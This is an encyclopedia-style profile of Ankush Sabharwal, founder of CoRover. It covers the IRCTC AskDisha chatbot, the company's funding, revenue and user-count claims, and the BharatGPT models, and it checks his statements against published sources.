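# Ankush Sabharwal, founder of CoRover and BharatGPT

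## From banking software to the Indian Railways assistant

Ankush Sabharwal is an Indian software engineer and entrepreneur who founded CoRover, a Bengaluru company that builds chat, voice and video assistants for government bodies and large firms. He was still its chief executive in November 2026, according to i24NEWS's *India has a different ambition in the global AI race* (2026). Cypher's *Ankush Sabharwal*, a speaker profile for an AI conference that year, also lists him as chief technology officer. CoRover is known for AskDisha, the assistant on the Indian Railways ticketing site, and, since December 2023, for BharatGPT, its language model for Indian languages.

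Conversational AI is software that answers people or carries out tasks for them through typed, spoken or video dialogue. An assistant is a single deployed product of this kind, including those called chatbots, voicebots or videobots. Many older assistants match a user's question to an entry in a fixed list and return a prewritten answer. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict language from large amounts of text and can therefore generate it, so an assistant that uses one can compose new answers. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on narrower data, costs far less than training a model from scratch. AskDisha started in 2018 as an assistant that matched questions to prewritten answers.

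### Education and early jobs

Sabharwal grew up in Rajouri, a remote district in the far north of India, and went to school in Jammu after his family moved there. He gave the fullest account of his early career to Sramana Mitra in *Bootstrapping an AI Chatbot Startup with a Paycheck* (2023), a six-part interview. Mitra supports founders who start companies while keeping a salaried job, and much of the interview is about doing that. Sabharwal told her that he took a bachelor's degree at Jammu University and was studying for a Master of Computer Applications when Wipro, a large Indian IT services company, selected him in 2004 for a four-year programme that combined study with work as a software engineer.

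He called the resulting qualification "equivalent to a MSc in Software Engineering" and did not name a university. His profiles, including Cypher's, list an MS in Software Engineering from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani (BITS Pilani). These are almost certainly the same degree. Wipro has run a work-and-study scheme, the Wipro Academy of Software Excellence, since 1995. *Wipro Academy of Software Excellence (WASE)* (2009), a recruitment text on the jobs blog postalljobs, describes an eight-semester off-campus MS for which BITS Pilani chose the teaching and examination methods and awarded the degree. The blog is a weak source, but Wipro's *Impact Assessment Report* confirms the partnership and the four-year length, and a BITS Pilani brochure lists Wipro Technologies among the companies taking part in its eight-semester Software Engineering programme. None of these documents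 mentions Sabharwal, so the identification is based on the matching dates, length and subject.

The interview transcript lists his first degree as "Computer Education", but the academy recruited graduates with a BSc, a BCA (Bachelor of Computer Applications) or a BCM. The transcriber may have misheard "Computer Applications", since a BCA is the usual route into the master's course he had begun.

Sabharwal earned his MBA from the Institute of Chartered Financial Analysts of India (ICFAI), according to Stackforce's *Ankush Sabharwal*, a career profile that reads as if he wrote it himself. He majored in international project management and minored in marketing. The profile gives no date for the degree, and the degree did not come up in the interview. Stackforce also lists executive courses in corporate finance at the Indian Institute of Management in Calcutta, entrepreneurship at MIT and artificial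 intelligence at Stanford. Cypher instead lists artificial intelligence at MIT and entrepreneurship at Stanford.

The same career profile clears up several company names that are wrong in Mitra's transcript. "Finistra" is Finastra, a banking-software firm that was called Misys when Sabharwal joined. "Ultisource", which appears in one instalment, is Altisource, and "Digital Hardware" is Digital Harbor.

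Sabharwal stayed at Wipro until November 2008, working on technology for banks and spending long periods in Cleveland and New York. Stackforce lists KeyBank as a separate employer for nearly the same months, though it was presumably the client he served. At Finastra he worked in Bengaluru and Paris on electronic banking portals and rose from senior software engineer to engineering manager. He told Mitra that he left in 2012, but also that he stayed five years, and five years better fits the profile's dates of December 2008 to October 2013. He then joined Altisource, whose software helps lenders service mortgages, and became a group manager there. According to Stackforce, he left in April 2016, spent six months at Digital Harbor and has been at CoRover since December 2016.

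### Founding CoRover

The business idea came from those years in banking. Sabharwal told Mitra that banks sold much the same savings and current accounts, often on technology from the same supplier, yet customers had a clear view of which bank was best. He concluded that the difference lay in how a bank dealt with its customers. People could now reach a company through many channels, and no company could keep adding call-centre staff to cover them all, especially to answer the same questions repeatedly.

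Software could take over those questions, but Sabharwal thought most assistants of the time did not work. Technology firms such as IBM sold tools for building them, and services firms such as Wipro and Infosys used those tools to build assistants for clients. Sabharwal wanted one company to do both jobs. He called this "Chatbot-as-a-Service". The client signs a contract, and CoRover supplies the technology and builds the assistant.

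He also told Mitra that CoRover could reach 90% accuracy with one sample phrasing for each thing a user might want, whereas developers using Google's Dialogflow had to supply at least 15. He cited no test, and the accuracy figure means little without the number of possible requests, since picking the right one out of twenty is much easier than picking it out of two thousand. Mitra questioned whether there had been a gap to fill, pointing out that automated customer support went back to the mid-1990s and that other start-ups were working on the same problem. Sabharwal replied that most of them had put a pleasant interface on open-source software. She asked whether CoRover had done the same, and he responded by talking about a competitor.

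CoRover tells a different founding story on its website. In 2014 Sabharwal was travelling by train from Delhi to Bengaluru when a fellow passenger's mother fell unconscious. Nobody could find a doctor, and the family had to get off at the next station. The next day, while looking for a socket to charge his phone, he met a doctor in another coach and began wondering whether an app could connect people on the same train, bus or flight. The two stories are compatible. The banking story explains the product, and the train journey would explain why CoRover began with travel. When explaining that choice to Mitra, Sabharwal said more generally that people need more help when they are away from home.

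Sources differ on who founded CoRover. MarcaMoney's *CoRover raises $4 million in Series A funding round* names Sabharwal, Kunal Bhakhri and Manav Gandotra. CoRover's own page adds Rahul Ranjan, while IndiaAI's *CoRover*, on the government's AI portal, lists only Sabharwal and Bhakhri. Sabharwal told Mitra that two friends joined as co-founders and invested, which fits the account with three founders.

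He set aside a quarter of his salary for the start-up. Friends contributed work, a small outside company did some of the development, and none of the founders worked on CoRover full-time. At one point the founder of a company he worked for offered to invest if he stayed. Sabharwal tried the arrangement, decided that CoRover needed all his time, and left with a small loan. The lender later waived the interest. The money did not cover his expenses, so he went back to Altisource, then moved to Digital Harbor.

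This sequence is hard to reconcile with the career profile, which shows one continuous period at Altisource and no outside job after November 2016. According to Mitra's introduction, the founders kept their jobs throughout the two years before their first customer went live. If Stackforce's dates are complete, Sabharwal's salary had stopped almost two years before that launch. He may equally have left a job off the profile.

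### Winning the railway contract

CoRover's first meaningful customer, in Sabharwal's words, was the Indian Railway Catering and Tourism Corporation (IRCTC), the state-owned company that sells Indian Railways tickets online. Many businesses at the time "were sceptical about the reliability and effectiveness of AI assistants," he told Gupta in *Conversational AI Architect*. Other vendors were quoting IRCTC six months to a year to build an assistant, he told Mitra. CoRover offered what he called a ready product, free of charge.

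"Ready" overstated the product's condition. In the same conversation he said it was at a nascent stage and agreed with Mitra that it was not fit for full public use. He said it took one to one and a half years to go live, and elsewhere that it took two to two and a half years "to convert IRCTC". The longer period may start from the first approach. If so, counting back from the launch in October 2018 puts that approach between April and October 2016, which would fit his recollection that he still had a job when he negotiated the deal.

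Sabharwal gave the product away to get users and their data. He argued that anyone could write an algorithm overnight, and that the better ones were often open source, but that data from real users was scarce. The first of the four phases in his plan for the company was to get the product ready, and he would not consider it ready until it had a hundred million users. IRCTC could supply them, along with publicity.

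### How the first AskDisha worked

Wrong answers were the main danger. Sabharwal said companies knew in those years that a user who got a wrong answer would post a screenshot of it on Twitter. CoRover therefore had its software confirm every question before answering, even when it had identified the user's meaning with 99% confidence. If someone typed a question about taking a pet on a train, AskDisha asked whether they wanted to know the process for carrying a pet on Indian Railways, and displayed the answer only after they said yes.

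Business Today's *IRCTC gets a new AI-based assistant called 'Disha' to help resolve problems* (2018), published the week of the launch, supports his account. It describes preset questions that popped up as the user began to type. If none matched, the user could enter the whole phrase, and the assistant would suggest related questions. Users could leave feedback and vote a suggestion down.

The method shifts the hardest step, working out what a user means, from the software to the user. When the software misunderstands, it offers an irrelevant suggestion instead of what might have been a false statement about refunds or luggage rules. The drawback is an extra click for everyone, including the many users whom the software had understood correctly. Confirming the question also doesn't fix a stored answer that is outdated or wrong. But each click shows which question a given phrasing stood for,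 which is the sort of data Sabharwal said he wanted.

Business Today found that the first version could not list the trains between two stations or check a booking's status by its PNR, the reference number on an Indian rail ticket. It could only direct users to the right page.

IRCTC launched its chatbot, AskDisha, on Saturday, 13 October 2018. Business Insider reproduces the Ministry of Railways' announcement, which carries that date, and Business Standard's *Now, IRCTC's chatbot 'AskDisha' will answer all your queries about trains*, a news agency report based on a railways statement, also gives the day as Saturday. The name stands for "Digital Interaction to Seek Help Anytime". The ministry called IRCTC the first government corporation in the country to start such a service. Sabharwal got the publicity he had hoped for. Land Rover also sent legal notices objecting to the name CoRover, which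 he had already registered as a trademark.

### Ten o'clock and the advertising money

Sabharwal told Mitra that India has more would-be travellers than seats, and that about 90% of the railway site's users arrive around ten in the morning, when new tickets go on sale. CoRover was then very new to handling security and performance at that scale.

IRCTC's figures confirm the morning spike but not the 90% figure. In IRCTC's *Internet Ticketing*, the busiest minute up to March 2025 was 10:01 in the morning, with 30,155 tickets sold. By August 2025 the record was 37,410, set at 10:02, according to ANI's *IRCTC sets new records in online ticket booking* (2026). The busiest hour that IRCTC reports, from ten to eleven on 21 March 2024, brought 185,513 bookings, about 15% of an average day's sales that year. But bookings are a poor measure of the crowd, since many people who log on at ten leave without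 a ticket. Demand has stayed high, and IRCTC sold a one-day record of 2,006,353 tickets on 7 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *IRCTC records highest 1-day booking of over 2mn tickets* (2026).

Advertising to these users also paid for the assistant. When IRCTC asked how CoRover would make money from a free product, Sabharwal proposed advertisements. IRCTC agreed and wanted a share. CoRover began with something like Google's AdSense, which places adverts automatically, and later added other advertising suppliers as well as music and games. It gave IRCTC a large share of the revenue. Sabharwal said that, with four million people a day on the website and more in the app, CoRover earned more this way than it would have from subscriptions.

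He gave no sum, even though Mitra had asked for one. IRCTC reports that its best day on Google Ad Manager, in October 2024, brought in a little over 1.4 million rupees, which suggests the scale of advertising on its platform. That figure dates from years later and covers IRCTC's own advertising, without showing how much came from the assistant.

CoRover kept quiet about the arrangement and presented itself as a subscription software company. Only three of its clients were ever on the advertising model. That model depended on traffic, which disappeared when Covid-19 stopped people travelling. Sabharwal said CoRover's revenue fell to zero.

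### Later functions and use

By February 2020, IRCTC had added Hindi to the originally English assistant, which was handling about 3,000 Hindi enquiries a day, according to Lokmat Times. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service hosts AskDisha, said in a 2021 press release that the assistant handled about 150,000 queries a day in total, with 90% accuracy and 85% positive feedback. Microsoft also said it had handled more than 10 billion interactions and helped 178 million passengers since its launch.

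At 150,000 queries a day, AskDisha would have taken about 120 million queries in the 27 months up to the press release. Earlier traffic may have been heavier, which could make the passenger figure plausible, but 10 billion interactions would still be about 80 for every query. An "interaction" must therefore be much smaller than a question, perhaps each suggestion on the screen. Microsoft, which was promoting a customer of its cloud business, did not define the term or explain how accuracy was measured.

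AskDisha 2.0 brought a bigger change because it could carry out transactions. According to CoRover's *AskDISHA 2.0*, passengers can book a ticket by typing, clicking or speaking in English, Hindi or Hinglish, a mixture of the two, and use a one-time code instead of their IRCTC password. Business Today (2025) described refunds for cancelled tickets and a 15-minute window for retrying a failed transaction. IRCTC itself lists chatbot booking among the services it promotes to users, and says it added generative AI, voice input and spoken replies on 31 December 2024. Generative AI let AskDisha compose answers as well as retrieve them, which was not possible in the 2018 design.

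Ticket sales are the clearest measure of the chatbot's use, because they are a definite count and the figures come from IRCTC. ANI, citing IRCTC data, reported that passengers booked about 812,000 reserved tickets through the chatbot in the financial year 2025–26, and called this "a major role". IRCTC was selling an average of 1.453 million tickets a day, so the chatbot's share was roughly 0.15%. Enquiries may well matter more to passengers than bookings do, but the IRCTC data ANI reported did not include the number of enquiries.

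Published complaints concern the ticketing platform as a whole. In a survey by the Indian firm LocalCircles, which drew more than 90,000 responses, 70% of users reported "forced action", mostly being logged out for no apparent reason while trying to book, according to IANS's *70 pc users report forced action on IRCTC platform* (2026). The railways minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had earlier acknowledged complaints about failed transactions and delayed refunds, as IANS's *IRCTC website records 99.98 pc uptime in April-October* reported. Some users again had trouble logging in during the festival rush on 10 November 2026, and IRCTC attributed the delays to the number of people trying at once, according to IANS's *IRCTC denies ticket booking outage* (2026).

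## Clients, funding, accounts and awards

### Banks and other financial clients

Around the time Covid-19 cut off its advertising income, CoRover gained its next important customer, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the UPI payment system. Sabharwal told Mitra that NPCI contacted CoRover first, as did 99% of the company's customers.

NPCI launched its assistant, PAi, in May 2020, going by the date on Beebom's *PAi Chatbot Gives Reliable Information About NPCI Services* (2020). According to NPCI's own announcement, published in India Education Diary as *NPCI launches AI virtual assistant PAi to create product awareness*, PAi answered typed or spoken questions in English and Hindi about UPI, RuPay cards, FASTag (the tag Indian drivers use to pay road tolls) and other NPCI products. Kunal Kalawatia, NPCI's chief of marketing, hoped it would teach people about these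 products and so encourage digital payments. The announcement does not mention making payments through PAi.

Sabharwal told Mitra that by September 2023 CoRover was "live with around 70 banks" and that finance and insurance had become its strongest sector. He also described a project the company had finished the day before for a large bank he did not name. Regulators kept changing the rules for one of the bank's processes, and the bank added each change to the software, which used that text to answer questions.

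In mid-2024, Sabharwal said that "more than 60 organisations" of all kinds were using CoRover's services, according to Inc42's *How BharatGPT’s Indic-First LLM Is Bridging Language Barriers, Empowering Enterprises*. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 70 banks. A single contract may have served many banks, but he did not explain how he counted either number.

### What the later assistants do

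LIC Mitra, the assistant for the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC), shows customers their past premiums, next due date and policy maturity date after they enter a policy number and date of birth, according to a CoRover press release in Outlook India. Anyone can use it to compare LIC's plans. It works by text or voice, in several languages, on LIC's website and app.

That description comes from CoRover, and an American competitor, Avaamo, also claims LIC as a client. In *Meet the largest IVA in the world, servicing 290 million policy holders*, Avaamo says it deployed an LIC assistant "across all customer touchpoints" in seven weeks and that the assistant handles 500,000 unique queries a month. LIC may have changed suppliers or used two at once. Avaamo's page has no date, so it is unclear which job came first.

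Chennai Police and CoRover set up kiosks with a video assistant that people can address in several languages, Inc42 reported. More than 50,000 people from Punjab, Bihar, Odisha and other states live in and around Chennai, and most do not speak Tamil, which makes it hard to register a complaint with the police. The Inc42 article does not quote a police officer or give the number of kiosks. CoRover's product sheet describes a police assistant that takes complaints, helps victims of online fraud and tracks the progress of a First Information Report, the document that opens an Indian police investigation. The sheet covers what CoRover offers police forces in general, and the Chennai kiosks may do less.

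For the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage to Prayagraj, CoRover worked with the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a government-backed online trading network. Sabharwal said the assistant offered real-time support to "millions of pilgrims". When Analytics Insight asked him in *From Mahakumbh to Metaverse, Taking AI Beyond Internet Connectivity* how he measured its effect where mobile coverage was poor, he dismissed "vanity metrics". He preferred measures including the number of pilgrims served, the time taken to resolve a query and feedback from local authorities, but gave no results for any of them.

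CoRover built Ask Vaani, an assistant for the state bus company KSRTC. Raghavendra Bhat, an officer at KSRTC, wrote in a testimonial on CoRover's own website that Ask Vaani was "helping millions of travelers" with questions in English and Kannada. CoRover has also built Kaushal Mitra for the government's Skill India programme, Chetna for the Delhi Metro and SEVA for SEBI, the capital markets regulator.

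Public bodies make up most of CoRover's advertised clients but supplied only 25% of its revenue in 2024, according to Inc42's *BharatGPT Maker CoRover Raises $4 Mn To Bolster Its GenAI Ops*. The rest came from private companies. One private-sector project was a tongue-twister contest for a chewing-gum brand, which people could play by voice on a basic phone without internet.

### Pricing by results

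Sabharwal says CoRover's fees depend on its product's results. "You pay us only when you save money," he said in exchange4media's *BharatGPT Founder's Warning* (2026), and he made the same offer for clients who earn more or whose customers are happy. A client with a large call centre, for example, would pay once the assistant had reduced the cost of answering calls.

Paying this way would appeal to a doubtful client because CoRover carries the risk of failure, but the gain is hard to measure. Both sides must agree on what the calls would have cost without the assistant, and they must define "happy" before CoRover can bill for it. Sabharwal did not describe a contract or say how many clients pay this way.

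He told exchange4media that this was how the business had been built, but other accounts suggest a mixture. The railway assistant ran on advertising, and when CoRover raised money in 2024 it was still exploring subscriptions, advertising and transaction fees. CoRover's 2026 sales presentation, *Elevating Enterprises with Human-Centric Conversational Agentic AI Platform, Impacting 1 Billion+ Lives*, puts "value-based pricing" in the second phase of the company's plan, after the goal of 100 million users. In the presentation, CoRover also promises clients tenfold revenue growth and 70% lower support costs, but does not link either figure to a named client.

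### Closing the US and UK companies

In 2021 CoRover was expanding abroad. IndiaAI reported that the company was supplying clients in the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Singapore. It quoted one satisfied client, Hajime Suzuki of the Japanese firm Innovation Hills. Suzuki was also CoRover's sales partner in Japan, so he had an interest in its success.

Three years later Sabharwal was closing the subsidiaries in the US and the UK. He told Inc42 that demand in India was strong and that he wanted to serve it first, though he planned to return to those markets in the long term. CoRover's enquiries in India rose from about 450 in 2023 to more than 900 a year later, and Sabharwal admitted that it was struggling to turn them into business without a dedicated sales team. Many were unlikely to become contracts. He had told Mitra that some of the people asking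 thought the product was free or inexpensive.

### Investors

CoRover's founders first funded the company themselves. It then raised money from angel investors, wealthy individuals who invest early in a company, shortly before the railway assistant went live in October 2018. Sabharwal has not said how much it raised. He later thanked one of the investors, R P Singh, for the initial funds and business advice.

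Canbank Venture Capital Fund, a subsidiary of the state-owned Canara Bank, invested in CoRover in July 2021. Pathak reports in *Venture Catalysts leads $4 Mn Series A round in CoRover* that the amount is undisclosed. Sabharwal told Mitra that total funding up to September 2023 was "around a million dollars", which Mitra called a small amount.

CoRover raised its largest known round, a Series A of $4 million (₹33.4 crore, or ₹334 million), in September 2024. A Series A is usually a start-up's first large round from professional investors. Venture Catalysts led the round, and Canbank invested again, alongside innovation centres at IIM Calcutta and IIIT Delhi, Lead Angels, Cogniphy, Karekeba Ventures and others.

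Some of that money may have reached CoRover earlier. *AI is Here to Cut Costs, Not to Replace Manpower* (Gupta, 2024) named Lead Angels, Karekeba and "Cognify" as investors in April, five months before the announcement. The company's accounts also suggest this. Infyner's *Corover Private Limited*, a profile drawn from the company registry, reports that CoRover had total assets of ₹35.9 crore at the end of March 2025 and that its net worth had risen by 313% over the year. Net worth cannot exceed total assets, so it grew by at most about ₹27 crore. If the full ₹33.4 crore was new share capital, at least ₹6 crore of it arrived before or after that financial year.

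HDFC Bank, India's largest private-sector lender, bought a stake in CoRover in August 2025. siliconindia's *HDFC Bank Invests in CoRover to Democratize AI Across India* (2025) reported that the amount was undisclosed. Arup Rakshit, the bank's head of treasury, said BharatGPT's range of Indian languages set CoRover apart. The purchase was the bank's first investment in generative AI, according to MIT SMR India's *Are Banks Emerging as the Next Big Funding Source for Indian Startups?* It is the latest known investment in CoRover.

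Sabharwal stressed to MIT SMR India that HDFC Bank had bought shares in CoRover, saying people assume that a bank listed among a company's investors has made a loan. He added that CoRover had also borrowed from HDFC "a couple of years ago" and had repaid the money. Infyner still lists an open charge, the registry's record of a secured loan, for ₹1.41 crore in the bank's favour, dating from February 2022. A charge stays open until someone files notice of repayment, so the entry does not prove that CoRover still owes the money.

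### Revenue and profit

Mitra thought Sabharwal's company was a $5 million business, but he told her that revenue had been $1.4 million "last year" and was doubling. Asked when it would reach $5 million, he said within three years, then raised the forecast to around $12 million. He was in effect predicting that revenue would keep doubling, since three doublings of $1.4 million make $11.2 million.

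Inc42's company data, which draw partly on statutory filings, show a smaller company than Sabharwal described. They put revenue at ₹6.9 crore (about $830,000) in FY24, the financial year that ended in March 2024, and ₹12.0 crore (about $1.4 million) in FY25. The dollar figures use 83.5 rupees to the dollar, Inc42's rate for the Series A. Sabharwal had already given $1.4 million as revenue for "last year" in the interview, which appeared seven months before FY25 began. If revenue had doubled annually from $1.4 million in FY23, it would have reached about $5.6 million in FY25.

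CoRover's revenue still grew quickly in FY25, by 73%. But if Sabharwal's figure of $1.4 million was correct for FY23, revenue must have fallen by about 40% in FY24, the year he said it was doubling. His figure cannot be checked directly because the published data does not include CoRover's FY23 revenue, and by "last year" he might have meant calendar year 2022.

CoRover's forecast of $12 million in revenue, or about ₹100 crore, cannot be checked yet, because the most recent accounts on Infyner's profile are for FY25. To reach it, CoRover would have to increase its revenue more than eightfold from its FY25 level.

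The ₹100 crore figure also appeared in 2024, when Inc42 reported that CoRover had secured projects worth more than that for the following 12 months. Most of those months fell in FY25, when CoRover's revenue was ₹12.0 crore. The value of signed projects is a different measure from annual revenue, but the gap is wide for work scheduled over one year.

Sabharwal's claim about profit is better supported, at least for the one year that can be checked. In September 2024 he told Inc42 that CoRover had been profitable for three years with "a consistent profit margin". Venture Intelligence's *Generative AI tool vo. BharatGPT raises funding from HDFC Bank* gives a profit of only about ₹0.01 crore (roughly $1,200) for FY24. In FY25 the company made ₹26.9 lakh (about $32,000) after spending ₹11.6 crore. Its profit margin rose from about 0.2% of revenue to 2.2%.

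### Counting users

CoRover's user count has grown much faster than its revenue. In its 2020 announcement, NPCI said CoRover's technology had more than 200 million consumers. IndiaAI reported over 400 million "unique users" in 2021. By April 2024 the company was claiming a billion, which Gupta compared with ChatGPT's roughly 100 million. Later that year Sabharwal said it was 1.3 billion.

Sabharwal told Inc42, "We have more than 130 Cr users who have access to our virtual assistants." Counting everyone with access would include every customer of a client that puts the assistant on its website, even those who have never used it. LIC alone would add 290 million policyholders, by Avaamo's figure, including those who deal only with an agent. A person who travels by train, pays through UPI and holds an LIC policy could be counted three times, unless CoRover can match people across its clients.

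The 1.3 billion figure is therefore better read as an estimate of potential reach. It equals about nine-tenths of India's population and is not comparable to the number of people who use ChatGPT.

Monthly active users, the people who use a product at least once in a given month, are a more informative measure, but CoRover's figures for these also vary. Its 2026 presentation gives more than 20 million, alongside a total of 1 billion users on one slide and 1.3 billion on another. A CoRover web page gives 25 million. CoRover's undated *Media Kit* gives 65 million, alongside a total of 1.8 billion "lives impacted". Even this highest monthly figure is less than 4% of the total beside it. An audience of 20 million to 65 million people a month would still be very large for a company of this size, though CoRover does not explain what it counts as active.

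IndiaAI reported more than 20 billion interactions in 2021, and the 2026 presentation gives the same figure, although the claimed number of users at least doubled in between. CoRover may not have updated the figure. The presentation ends with a disclaimer that its figures are "indicative (may or may not be actual)".

Its count of business customers also depends on how it labels them. The presentation lists 50,000 "Enterprises/Researchers/Developers", a group that could include anyone who has tried the software. The media kit gives the number as 90,000 and, in one place, calls them all enterprises.

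### Awards

CoRover and Sabharwal list the following awards in the presentation and the media kit. Gupta is the source for the AskSarkar result.

| Award | Year | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Leadership Award, for innovation using technology | 2019 | None named |
| AatmaNirbhar Bharat App Innovation Challenge, top three (AskSarkar) | 2020 | Government of India, with support from NITI Aayog and the Atal Innovation Mission |
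| National Startup Award | 2022 | Government of India |
| Aegis Graham Bell Award, for innovation in AI | 2022 | Aegis |
| Entrepreneur of the Year | 2023 | None named |
| Innovator of the Year | 2024 | None named |
| Emerge 50 | Not given | Nasscom, the Indian software industry association |
| Combat Covid-19 Challenge (AskDoc.ai) | Not given | None named |
| Company of the Year | Not given | None named |
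| Governor Award | Not given | None named |
| Top 10 AI companies; top 10 AI influencers | Not given | None named |

The government awards are the most meaningful, because a reader can tell who gave them and for what. AskSarkar, the product recognised in the 2020 challenge, uses government and other verified sources to answer questions about public services in more than 12 languages. CoRover calls itself a "winner" of that challenge, while Gupta reports a place in the top three. Both could be accurate if the organisers gave prizes to all three. Many magazines and conferences give out "Entrepreneur of the Year" and "Innovator of the Year" titles, so these are impossible to assess without the organiser's name.

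## BharatGPT and the claims made for it

CoRover applied to register BharatGPT as a trademark in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bharat is the Hindi name for India, and GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Inc42 reported that CoRover also filed for a patent on the model and launched it in December 2023. Three months before the launch, Sabharwal had told Mitra only that a generative product was coming "soon".

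CoRover sells BharatGPT to organisations, which use it to build assistants for their own customers. On its launch page, *BharatGPT*, CoRover says a business can create an assistant "in a few seconds" by adding its documents, but the page's headline gives the time as a few minutes. There is no public version like ChatGPT. When exchange4media asked Sabharwal why in September 2026, he argued that established companies already know their customers, while a consumer product would need heavy spending on marketing and on changing people's habits. He did not rule out releasing one.

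### Other projects with similar names

Akash Ambani, chairman of the mobile operator Reliance Jio, said at IIT Bombay's 2023 Techfest that Jio was working with the institute on an AI model called Bharat GPT. Sabharwal told Inc42 that CoRover had thought of the name first. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the professor leading the IIT Bombay project, told Analytics India Magazine, "We are building foundational models from scratch". The IIT Bombay group later announced Hanooman, a series of LLMs for Indian languages, according to Vision IAS's *BharatGPT group led by IIT Bombay to launch ‘Hanooman’ a ChatGPT-like service*.

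Ramakrishnan now directs BharatGen, a government-funded project that began in 2024. IIT Bombay leads it with other universities. CoRover's product is separate from all of these, but the similar names have caused at least one error about who funded it.

### How a question reaches the model

According to CoRover's launch page, BharatGPT sends a question to the LLM only if three simpler methods can't deal with it. It first suggests questions that fit the context, much as AskDisha did in 2018. It then tries rules written in Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML), which pair a pattern of words with a fixed reply. After that it uses a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to recognise what a user wants.

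The main reason is cost. An LLM needs expensive graphics processors (GPUs) for every answer, and many users ask the same few questions. Stored replies are also safer, because the client can approve the wording in advance. But an early layer can match a question wrongly and return a stored reply when the LLM would have interpreted the question correctly. CoRover gives no figure for the share of questions that reach the LLM, so it is hard to know how much an assistant relies on BharatGPT's generative model.

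Sabharwal explained the arrangement to Inc42 using the example of PAi, NPCI's assistant, which is more than three years older than BharatGPT. PAi returns a stored answer to any question on NPCI's list of frequently asked questions. If it has no stored answer, it uses BharatGPT to write one "along with the references". A user who asks what UPI is would probably get a stored answer, and one who describes an unusual payment problem might get one written by BharatGPT.

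CoRover wants these generated replies to be grounded in the client's documents. The software searches those documents for relevant passages and gives them to the LLM with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Inc42 illustrated the limits with a school assistant that uses Class V material and may therefore answer a Class XII pupil's question on the same topic inadequately. Grounding also fails when the search finds the wrong passage, the document is out of date or the model misinterprets it. References help because they let users check the source.

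### What the partners supply

BHASHINI, the government's translation programme, provides much of the language coverage. CoRover advertises voice support in more than 14 Indian languages and text support in 22, both in partnership with BHASHINI. NVIDIA's *CoRover.ai Delivers Scalable and Cost-Efficient AI for Indian Markets* describes BharatGPT itself as "fine-tuned for 22 Indic languages", but the documentation for CoRover's 3.2-billion-parameter model lists only 11. The other languages may depend on translating text before and after the model processes it, or on a model CoRover has not published.

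Google Cloud hosted BharatGPT at launch. CoRover connected its platform to Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models, so clients could use Google's AI as well.

NVIDIA supplies the GPUs and several layers of software. NeMo is a toolkit for training and customising models, and Riva handles speech. TensorRT makes a trained model run faster, and Triton manages requests from many users at once. In a case study promoting its products, NVIDIA reports that these tools cut the wait for the first word of an answer by 70% and raised the speed of the rest by 20% to 25%, but it does not describe the earlier set-up. In February 2026 CoRover announced that it was also using NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI sovereignty can coexist with global collaboration*).

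### What CoRover built and what it adapted

In 2023 Sabharwal told Mitra where the technology came from: "We have taken open source." He said CoRover used several models because they were good at different things, and that it had fine-tuned them and "added our own parameters". He did not name the models or say how many parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) CoRover had added.

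The models that CoRover later published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are easier to examine. CoRover released the first, BharatGPT-3B-Indic, in December 2024, going by the date on its *BharatGPT-3B-Indic* (2024). The model card, a document published with the model, lists its size as 3.21 billion parameters and its type as "Finetuned", but does not name the model that CoRover started from.

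CoRover very likely built its model on the larger version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released three months before CoRover's model. In a copy of the model card, CoRover's *BharatGPT 3B Indic*, the loading instructions call a Llama model class, the software for running models with the Llama design. (The code misspells the class name, so it would fail as written.) Other developers use that design too, so the class alone proves little. But Llama 3.2 comes in sizes of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, and the larger version has exactly 3.21 billion. If that version is the base, CoRover either added no parameters or merged them into the existing ones, which some fine-tuning methods do.

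CoRover warns on the card that the model is not suitable as a standalone chatbot because its knowledge is out of date. It recommends using the model for RAG or fine-tuning it further. The model's licence allows only academic and research use. CoRover reported more than 2,000 downloads within days of the release. Hugging Face later counted 62 downloads in one month and 145 in another.

BharatGPT Mini followed in June 2025. It has about 534 million parameters, and CoRover designed it for devices with little computing power. CoRover trained it on a "proprietary conversational dataset", according to Analytics Insight's *CoRover Unveils BharatGPT Mini at VivaTech Paris 2025*. According to the model card for the published version, BharatGPT-mini-Indic, CoRover made it by fine-tuning an earlier BharatGPT-mini on Indian-language data. That earlier model had been trained on large public collections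 of text, but the card does not make clear whether CoRover trained it.

The sample code on the same card suggests that Mini's raw output needs a lot of checking. It replaces a reply with "Sorry, I don't know the answer to that" if the reply is too repetitive, runs past 40 words or ends on a word such as "and". It also blocks phrases labelled "obvious garbage" in a comment, including "affordable price point" and "digital commerce solutions". The prompt includes an instruction not to generate advertisements. The training data presumably included marketing copy.

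CoRover's newest published model is BharatGPT-Instruct, from June 2026. Its page on the model-hosting service Featherless AI, *BharatGPT-Instruct* (2026), describes it as a fine-tuned version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. CoRover's Hugging Face page, also titled *BharatGPT-Instruct*, has the tag "gemma4" and lists English as the model's only language.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | Licence |
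|---|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGPT-3B-Indic | December 2024 | 3.21 billion | Not named; very likely Llama 3.2 3B | Non-commercial |
| BharatGPT Mini | June 2025 | About 534 million | BharatGPT-mini; origin unclear | Non-commercial |
| BharatGPT-Instruct | June 2026 | 5.1 billion | Gemma | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |

Chowdhary asked Sabharwal in February 2026 whether BharatGPT was India's own AI or "just ChatGPT with an Indian wrapper". The published models are not ChatGPT wrappers, since anyone who downloads one can run it without contacting OpenAI. But CoRover says its wider platform combines older language software and grounded generation with "Generally Available LLMs", which would include other companies' models.

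### Benchmarks and accuracy

The model cards contain no benchmark results. CoRover published some in April 2026 in *Small Model, Big Impact* and called the evaluation "independent", although according to a disclaimer at the end, the authors ran the tests themselves. The 3B model had the highest average score of six models across 15 tasks. It scored 78.7 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 75.7 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 73.4 on ARC-Easy (school science).

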